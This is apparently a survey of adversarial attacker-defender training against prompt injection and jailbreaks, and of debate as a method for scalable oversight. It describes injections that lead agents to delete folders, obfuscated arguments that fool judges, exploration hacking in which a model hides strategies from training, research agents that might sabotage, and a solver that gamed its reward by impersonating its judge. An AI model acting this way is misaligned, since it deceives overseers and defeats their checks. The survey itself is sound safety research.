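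GPT-Red mainly learned prompt injection, or overriding a model's instructions with text that has no authority to do so. In a direct injection, a user tries to override rules set by the developer. In an indirect injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a webpage. Developers often train models on collections of known attacks, but Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that models overfit to those attacks and stay vulnerable to attackers that adapt.

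### The GPT-Red training loop

Each round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training system picks a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender delete a folder.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. The results of these trials don't count.
3. The attacker submits a final version, and automatic checks decide whether it is valid.
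4. The defender encounters the attack partway through its task and continues from there.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The trials in step 2 make the attacker considerably stronger. In a test with a frozen attacker, revising an attack after each query succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

The attacker earns its reward if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't succeed by refusing to do anything. The game is usually not zero-sum, because neither side earns its reward if the attack fails and the defender fails its task. In many of the direct-injection tasks, however, a program checks whether the defender broke a rule, and one side succeeds only if the other fails.

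The validity checks stop the attacker from winning in ways that a real outsider could not. The attacker may change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and some tasks also restrict the attack's length or format. Programs and language models check these limits, and an invalid attack gets no reward. GPT-Red also trained on some jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help that a model should refuse. For these, the checks reject requests that only ask the model to translate or reword harmful material the attacker has supplied.

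### Cross-play between attackers and defenders

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller runs, which used only direct injections and a smaller model as the defender. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a working attack, dipped as the defender learned to resist that attack, and rose again when the attacker found another. This pattern alone could reflect either cycling or progress.

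Cross-play between checkpoints is better evidence of progress. Later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones against every defender checkpoint. The defender's robustness on held-out direct injections also rose fairly steadily. The more complex attacks appeared only later in training.

These results make simple cycling unlikely in that run, but the cross-play result ranks the attackers and is weaker evidence about the defenders, whose progress shows mainly in the held-out tests. Early attackers may have done badly partly because they had not yet learned to use the trials well. All the checkpoints came from one training run in a small experiment, not from the full GPT-Red run.

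### Freezing one side

Freezing one side tests whether it helps for both to learn. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, defenders became robust fastest and ended up most robust when their attacker was also learning. Defenders trained against a frozen attacker were weaker, even when that attacker could revise its attacks through trial and error.

*CoDeL* (2026), a study of indirect injection, reports that the success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 40% to under 5% in three rounds of defender training, leaving the defender little more to learn from them. When the attacker kept learning too, its success rate fell from 29% to 3% over ten rounds. That low final rate could mean either that the defender was strong or that the attacker had got stuck. When only the attacker learned, its success rate rose from 27% to 66%, so its training method could at least find new attacks against a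 fixed defender.

An attacker that trains against a frozen defender tends to specialize. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers trained this way worked mainly against that defender and were more likely to settle on a few strategies, but they don't show the data. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give figures for jailbreaks in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their system, Self-RedTeam, trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. When they trained only the attacker, one of 35 tactics accounted for 86% of its attacks, whereas with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

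They also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. This defender soon produced almost no harmful answers to those attacks but did less well on others. On WildJailbreak, the benchmark where the original 14B model was weakest, attacks succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after defender-only training and 37% after self-play. On another benchmark, a collection of jailbreaks known as DAN ("do anything now"), attacks succeeded about 10% of the time after either kind of training.

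### One defender or several

Self-play against a single defender can still produce a narrow attacker. In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the attacker often settled on one class of attacks. If an attacker is rewarded only for success, its training doesn't encourage it to try other attacks as long as that class keeps working.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with jailbreaks. Both sides' rewards fluctuated and then levelled off after about 500 steps, but the attacks became less varied. Two techniques for keeping the attacker's wording more random did not fix this, because many wordings can express the same strategy. The researchers think this lack of variety may explain why their defender did poorly on DAN. The stable rewards therefore did not show that the defender could resist attacks in general. Self-RedTeam's attacks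 stayed more varied with only one defender, so training against a learning defender sometimes keeps attacks varied, but not reliably.

OpenAI's solution was to use many defenders with different strengths, much as population training does. If each defender resists a different class of attacks, no single class works against them all, and the attacker has to use its trials to find each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. They don't report whether defenders trained against this kind of attacker are more robust than those trained against an attacker that faced only one defender, so it is unclear how much the variety helps.

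*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of indirect injection, found that keeping old opponents in training had a small effect. The defender completed its task without falling for an attack 51.7% of the time when both sides faced only current opponents, 52.2% when the defender also faced old attackers, 52.7% when the attacker also faced old defenders, and 54.1% when both sides also faced old opponents. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

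### Zero-sum rewards and shared models

Liu and colleagues chose a zero-sum game for Self-RedTeam because it let them prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt.

The proof relies on the defender being able to score zero by refusing any request, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, which scores below zero, the attacker could gain by always using that prompt, so the players would not be at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the model assigning the scores judges the answer safe. Self-RedTeam's actual training also adds rewards that are not zero-sum, such as one for following the required format.

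Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum game is too easy for the attacker. If the attacker wins whenever the defender answers badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their system, AdvGame, the attacker must instead make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. They also use separate models for the two roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender.

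Bullwinkel and colleagues compare both systems with their own, AdvGRPO, using the same 7B model as the defender in all three. The table shows how often attacks from four benchmarks succeeded.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
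| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

AdvGame did best or tied for best on every benchmark, but part of its safety came from refusing more requests. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, its defender answered 81%, down from 96% before training. The systems also use different judges and learning algorithms, so the table doesn't show whether separate models or the different rewards explain AdvGame's results.

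In AdvGRPO, training against the larger attacker produced a more robust defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that when both sides started untrained, the defender pulled ahead, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first.

### Results for GPT-5.6

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), it finished training before generating attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. The two models therefore did not train together through self-play. Over several releases, though, the process amounted to a slow alternation between training the attacker and training the defender, since OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train earlier models.

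GPT-Red was a strong attacker outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human competitors. GPT-5.6 resisted it far better. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Where the sources distinguish between versions, the figures are for Sol, the largest.

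| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | 3.77% |
| Human attacks from the same competition | 0% |
| Known attacks through search results and function calls | 9% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row is the hardest test of generalisation. It includes attacks that had already succeeded against other models, and types of task that the robustness training left out, such as agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in every category and 89% in the best one. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors and ambiguous tasks make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

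The 3.77% is an average per attempt, and a persistent attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 18 attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. OpenAI's tests also left out the additional safeguards used in its products.

Robustness improved less against the kinds of attack that GPT-Red had trained on less. Wallace and colleagues say it had relatively little training on jailbreaks and on attacks that unfold over several messages. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on multi-message jailbreaks, according to the system card. OpenAI calls that evaluation directional, but the result fits the view that adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of attack tried during training.

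### Training a new attacker against the finished defender

A harder test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it from scratch, but Wallace and colleagues do not report doing this. In their tests, GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, but it did not learn from one scenario to the next, and GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Go, a newly trained attacker found weaknesses in the nine-round defender, at least when the defender's search was limited.

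Zhang and colleagues came closer to such a test. Their co-training reduced the success rate of indirect injections from 41% to 26%. They then used the trained attackers against two stronger models, and trained the defender to imitate the runs in which those models stayed safe and finished the task. This lowered the rate to 0.2%. When they froze the final defender and continued training an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%.

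That is encouraging, but the attacker started from a checkpoint of the same co-training run, so it may have the same blind spots. The attacker and defender also share a base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of attacker might find weaknesses theirs missed.

An outside benchmark suggests that this matters. When GPT-5.4 wrote and adapted the attacks, 37% succeeded against the untrained model and 14% against the final defender. The untrained model had been about as vulnerable in the original test, at 41%, so training protected the defender much less against the unfamiliar attacker. The imitation stage, which had helped a lot in the original test, lowered the success rate here only from 16% to 14%. It helped much more against a separate set of fixed attacks, where the rate fell from 17% to 2%.

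Self-RedTeam's 14B defender also remained vulnerable to an unfamiliar attacker. Liu and colleagues tested it with X-Teaming, in which other language models plan and carry out jailbreaks over several messages. These attacks succeeded 76% of the time before training and 66% afterwards.

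## The argument that debate training leads to honest answers

When an attacker and a defender train together, a program or a model can usually check whether an attack worked. Debate uses the same kind of competition for questions whose answers the judge cannot check directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to train AI systems that know more than they do. The game goes like this:

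1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge, or a model trained to predict human verdicts, decides which debater said the most true and useful things.
4. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

One model can play both sides, which makes this self-play. After training, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

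Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater raises the point that hurts the other's case most. Similarly, a novice can judge a game of Go between two strong players by counting the final score.

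The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". To get from there to honest AI systems takes four premises:

1. The judge rewards correct claims often enough.
2. Honest play wins at equilibrium.
3. Training gets close to equilibrium.
4. The remaining errors are rare enough to tolerate.

### Whether the judge rewards correct claims

A judge can make many mistakes without ruining the training if its errors are random. If a judge picks the correct side 60% of the time on every question, honest debaters beat liars 60% of the time, so training favours honesty, though slowly. A judge that is always right on 95% of questions and always wrong on the other 5% is more accurate on average, but it teaches the debaters to give wrong answers to that 5%.

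In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) therefore worry only about systematic errors, such as those caused by human biases. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. A model that stands in for the human judge can add systematic errors of its own.

An experiment in *AI safety via debate* shows how successful lies tend to exploit a judge's weak points. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and argued for different answers by taking turns to reveal six of its pixels. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Most of the successful lies passed off other digits as an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest debater could not point to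 a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. The debaters planned their moves by search and did not learn, so the experiment tested the judge and the rules but not the training.

Whether debate rewards honesty also depends on the scoring rule. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Scoring each debater by the logarithm of that probability fixes this. The honest debater then trails by 0.02 when the claim is true but leads by 5.3 when it is false, for an average lead of about 0.09.

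### What perfect debaters could prove

The argument that debaters are honest at equilibrium begins with a theorem in which a program H replaces the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The more statements the debaters make, the harder the questions H can settle.

| Statements | The answer to question q is yes if | Complexity class |
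|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P |
| Alice makes one | some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number, in turn | Alice can make H accept whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that every such problem has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer.

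Suppose Alice claims there are 26 prime numbers from 1 to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong half and Alice splits it again. After at most seven splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime. Settling a dispute over the number of primes up to 2^n would take about n splits.

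Alice can't win by lying here, but only because Bob always knows which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, which real debaters don't have.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that this gap matters in practice. In debates between people about physics problems, the dishonest side could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, even though neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

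Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number, and no known method does this efficiently. Splitting the range again leaves the opponent with the same problem.

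A debater can support a doubtful answer with a subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the answer were wrong, then support that subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

A judge can't easily reject long arguments that hide a flaw without also rejecting honest ones. Suppose one argument has 1,000 sound steps and another has 999 sound steps and one flaw. Checking one step of the flawed argument at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, and in both cases the opponent can only say that there may be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could verify with it, and that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough for them to verify.

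One response is to make the debaters write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computation, which it offers to justify self-play training. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when broken into steps that a human can judge.

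### An equilibrium that is honest a third of the time

An invented game shows what obfuscation could do to the equilibrium. Each debater chooses one of three strategies:

- **Honest argument** beats blanket suspicion, because it is short enough for the judge to check.
- **Obfuscation** beats honest argument, because the honest debater looks for the flaw and can't find it.
- **Blanket suspicion**, which dismisses every long argument without looking for a flaw, beats obfuscation.

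If every win is worth 1, this game is rock-paper-scissors. At its only equilibrium, exploitability is zero, but each debater argues honestly only a third of the time. Averaging, population training and regularisation can all help training reach that equilibrium, but none of them makes the debaters argue honestly more often once there.

To get more honesty, the rules of the debate have to change the payoffs. Let obfuscation's win over honest argument be worth a, and keep the other wins at 1. The equilibrium becomes:

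| a | Honest argument | Obfuscation | Blanket suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Below 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As long as obfuscation still beats honest argument, making it less profitable never raises the share of honest play above half, because doing so also removes the reason to be suspicious. Once obfuscation loses to honest argument, even slightly, honesty beats every other strategy. A debate protocol therefore has to make honest argument beat obfuscation.

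### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to do this by no longer requiring anyone to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random with Bob's probability.
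2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate for the claim under discussion is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice gains if these new estimates imply that the earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

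Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. By his account, each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, but any conclusion that requires all ten is certainly false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

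But Bob could say the same when all ten subclaims are true. He would then be completely wrong about the conclusion, while each of his estimates for the subclaims would be off by only 0.1, so Alice could recover little by exposing him. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend too delicately on their parts. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if

```
P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ·ε
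whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε
```

however the changes are correlated. A July 2026 revision introduced this definition to correct an error in the main theorem. Here are the smallest values of ρ for three arguments.

| Argument | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| All ten subclaims must be true | 10 |
| Most of 99 studies must support the claim, and 66 do | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 studies must support the claim, and 50 do | 50 |

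With 66 supporting studies, at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority (66/17 is about 3.9), while with 50, a single error is enough.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late in the debate more than recovers her earlier losses. If she can answer every subclaim and her breakdown is stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth of the breakdown. If she often lies, some Bob can hold her below that, even when her argument is unstable. A true claim with only unstable arguments therefore fails too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe but less useful. They suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one wrong step can ruin the whole argument, and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

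The result requires training to come very close to equilibrium. It guarantees that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if neither player can gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. For an error rate below 5% with ρ = 4 and d = 5, that limit is 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024, in a game where the last round alone can be worth 1. The same limit applies to the share of questions without a stable, answerable breakdown, which can be at most about one in 400,000. These conditions are sufficient, and weaker ones might be enough in practice.

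The guarantee for Bob also has limited practical use. The upper limit on the computation he needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, so each additional subclaim raises the limit at least eightfold. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

### Making honesty the best reply to everything

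The equilibrium in prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training after each update to Alice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her argument is more sensitive to errors than the rules allow, Bob points this out and wins. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until a human judges the last one.

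Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support her, and puts the share at two thirds, when at most half do. She must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ per round, or 1/ρ^d over a debate of d rounds.

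Each player now has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other no matter what the opponent does. Li and colleagues argue that this should make training much more stable, but they don't test it. Their proof also covers every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate is correct only on average.

However, the training signal is weak. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is one in 1,024 per debate. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human for verdicts and can't use knowledge of how the human reaches them. A dominant strategy also doesn't always earn strictly more than the alternatives. When Alice is always honest and her argument passes the sensitivity check, Bob loses whichever subclaim he picks, so the reward doesn't keep his skill from fading. Programming Bob's rule instead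 of training it might solve this, since the rule doesn't require him to know which subclaims are false.

### Whether training gets close to equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it.

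The sketch requires an approximate global equilibrium, at which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy, however different. A local equilibrium, at which no small change helps, is not enough. A developer would have to show that an efficient pair of equilibrium players exists, that training has settled, and that it has settled at an approximate global equilibrium. For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues offer evidence that learning curves are flattening. For the third, they note that some small games of this type are quick to solve, but concede that this leaves much uncertainty about neural networks.

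*AI safety via debate* describes how training could cycle instead of settling. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they forget how to catch lies, and a debater that goes back to lying wins for a while. Whether the finished model was honest would then depend on when the developer stopped training. Training against a pool of past opponents may prevent the cycle, but according to the paper, this is not guaranteed.

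Training can appear to have finished when both debaters overlook the same kind of flaw. Their rewards level off and later checkpoints can beat earlier ones, as happened with KataGo before the ring attack. But the pair is not at a global equilibrium, because a different Bob could still win by pointing out the flaw. The developer's estimate of the error rate would hold only while such flaws stayed rare.

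Debate training could reach a local equilibrium where both debaters are persuasive but dishonest. Suppose a complete honest argument would beat a slick falsehood, but a partial one would lose. A debater that gradually becomes more honest then loses reward before it gains any, so training pushes it back towards dishonesty. A model could also keep itself at such an equilibrium by exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main danger, though they say this is mostly a hunch.

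Buhl and colleagues propose several ways to detect exploration hacking, including freezing Alice and training Bob further. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not relying on Bob to hold back. Researchers have tested Go programs the same way, by training an attacker against them, and a failed attack is just as inconclusive here. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

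### When beating the last opponent is not enough

Even if honesty is always the better choice, the training rule can lead debaters away from it. In another invented game, each debater chooses whether to be honest and picks rock, paper or scissors as a style of argument. An honest debater gains h from a dishonest one, and the debater whose style beats the other's gains s. Honesty is the transitive part of the game and style is the cyclic part.

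The table gives the payoff of each possible reply to an honest debater who uses rock.

| Reply | h = 2, s = 1 | h = 1, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rock | 0 | 0 |
| Honest paper | 1 | 2 |
| Honest scissors | −1 | −2 |
| Dishonest rock | −2 | −1 |
| Dishonest paper | −1 | 1 |
| Dishonest scissors | −3 | −3 |

The best response in both columns is honest paper. A learner that always finds the full best response stays honest even as its style cycles from rock to paper to scissors.

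Now suppose training accepts any new version that beats the last one. When honesty outweighs style, only honest paper beats honest rock, so an honest learner stays honest. When style outweighs honesty, dishonest paper beats honest rock too. Three replies then beat a dishonest opponent, and two of them are honest. If the learner picks at random among the winning replies, an honest version is followed by a dishonest one half the time, and a dishonest version is followed by an honest one two thirds of the time. In the long run, four out of seven versions are honest.

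A judge who only names a winner causes a similar problem. When style outweighs honesty, paper beats rock whether the debater playing it is honest or dishonest. Both earn the same reward, so even a full best response may be dishonest. Scoring the margin of victory would restore the bonus for honesty. Varied opponents would also help. Against honest opponents who use all three styles equally, an honest debater breaks even, while a dishonest one wins a third of its debates and loses two thirds, because honesty decides the debates in which the styles match.

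### Oversight scaling laws

Some forecasts of oversight use models that cannot represent such cycles. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, each with an Elo rating for that contest. The rating rises linearly with general ability between a floor and a ceiling. They fitted these curves for four games, including debate, and used them to study chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

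Suppose the overseer's role gives an advantage of 400 Elo points, and the system to be overseen is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. If the first overseer checks the system directly, the two are even, so oversight succeeds half the time. If it instead oversees a model halfway between them, which then oversees the system, the overseer leads by 200 points at each of the two steps. Oversight then succeeds 76% of the time at each step, or 58% overall. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail. For a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% in debate and about 9% to 14% in the other three games.

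These calculations assume that skill at a game can be measured on a single scale, which rules out strategic cycles such as the one between honest argument, obfuscation and suspicion. In a chain of overseers, a step that looked safe could fail if the stronger system had found its overseer's blind spot. Engels and colleagues' estimates are therefore most useful for systems that have not trained to beat a particular overseer, whereas debaters train to win over their judge.

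### Whether training tolerates exploitable helpers

Judges and reward models are helpers, meaning AI systems whose verdicts train another system. The Go attacks prompted a dispute about how much it matters if a helper is exploitable. The research organisation FAR AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that weaknesses in helpers are the most worrying kind, because they can affect what the main system learns.

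Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. He argued that in ordinary training from human feedback, a model may learn to exploit its reward model, but people then rate the outputs, the reward model learns from those ratings, and the exploit stops working. On this view, a weak reward model only means that developers need more human ratings, and the same should hold for debate. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the Go attacks, largely agreed about ordinary human feedback. He wrote that, at worst, the model would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous.

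He had two objections, though. One is that training could require an enormous number of corrections. Suppose an argument can fool the judge through any combination of 20 features. Twenty corrections are enough if each fixes one feature everywhere, but it could take about a million if each fixes only one exact combination.

Evidence on how far corrections generalise is mixed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a model to find poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then adds those answers to the reward model's training. The paper reports that this made later training from human feedback more stable and effective. In Go, by contrast, *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that defences stopped the known attacks but not new kinds.

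Gleave's other objection is that people can correct an exploit only if they recognise it, and debate is meant for questions they can't judge unaided. The best reply he could see is to have the judge answer "I don't know" when an argument looks suspicious, and let further debate settle the matter. He thinks this may be easier than making the judge fully robust, but still hard.

Greenblatt's reply therefore works well for mistakes that a model of the judge makes but a person would not. It does little for mistakes that people also make, because their ratings would contain the same errors. The opposing debater might expose these shared mistakes, but only if honest play already wins at equilibrium and training has found that equilibrium.

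### Whether the remaining errors are tolerable

Buhl and colleagues don't require perfect honesty, because they limit their sketch to low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause serious harm. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. Developers keep training it through debate while it is in use, so that its error rate doesn't rise. They use a paper only if it passes several further debates.

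Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs 20 bad actions. If the errors are independent, only about 0.3% of runs contain 20 or more. But the average would also be 1% if every action were bad in one run out of a hundred and none were bad in the rest. This could happen if the judge had a blind spot and the agent learned to recognise tasks where the judge can't catch bad actions. The resets are meant to stop errors from adding up across runs, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

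A low rate of false answers also does not rule out every harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest and follow the rules but still disclose information through the transcript that they should not.

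## What happened when language models were trained to debate

Researchers have tested debate training mostly on questions with known answers, so they can check separately whether the debaters' strategies stabilized, whether the model's answers improved and whether the judge stayed accurate. A training run can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

### An early result from reading comprehension

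Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of Llama-3-8B read the story, and one was assigned to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the debaters' speeches and the passages they quoted. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side and was trained to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

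The model's expected win rate, estimated from Elo ratings in a tournament between checkpoints, rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate.

Rebuttals contributed little to this gain. On average, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases whose authors never saw each other's arguments. Debate training did make the model use more evidence, with the final version quoting almost twice as many words from the story as the first.

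The experiment mainly tested the judge. The researchers assigned the sides, so the debaters had no answers of their own to improve. Training consisted of two rounds on stored debates, too few to show whether the debaters' strategies would settle or keep cycling.

### DeepMind's solver and critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and let it choose its own answers. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than the larger model could before training, but the larger model soon overtook it.

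Each debate went like this:

1. The solver reasoned in private, then wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, the same model with a different prompt, read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

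For each problem, the training system picked one of the two turns at random, sampled several versions of it and played each one out. About half the data therefore trained the solver and the other half the critic. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
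|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Holds steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The 2.1-point gain is based on only four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

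The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop training.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Without one, the solver learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A solver that faced a critic did not learn to impersonate the judge or critic, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

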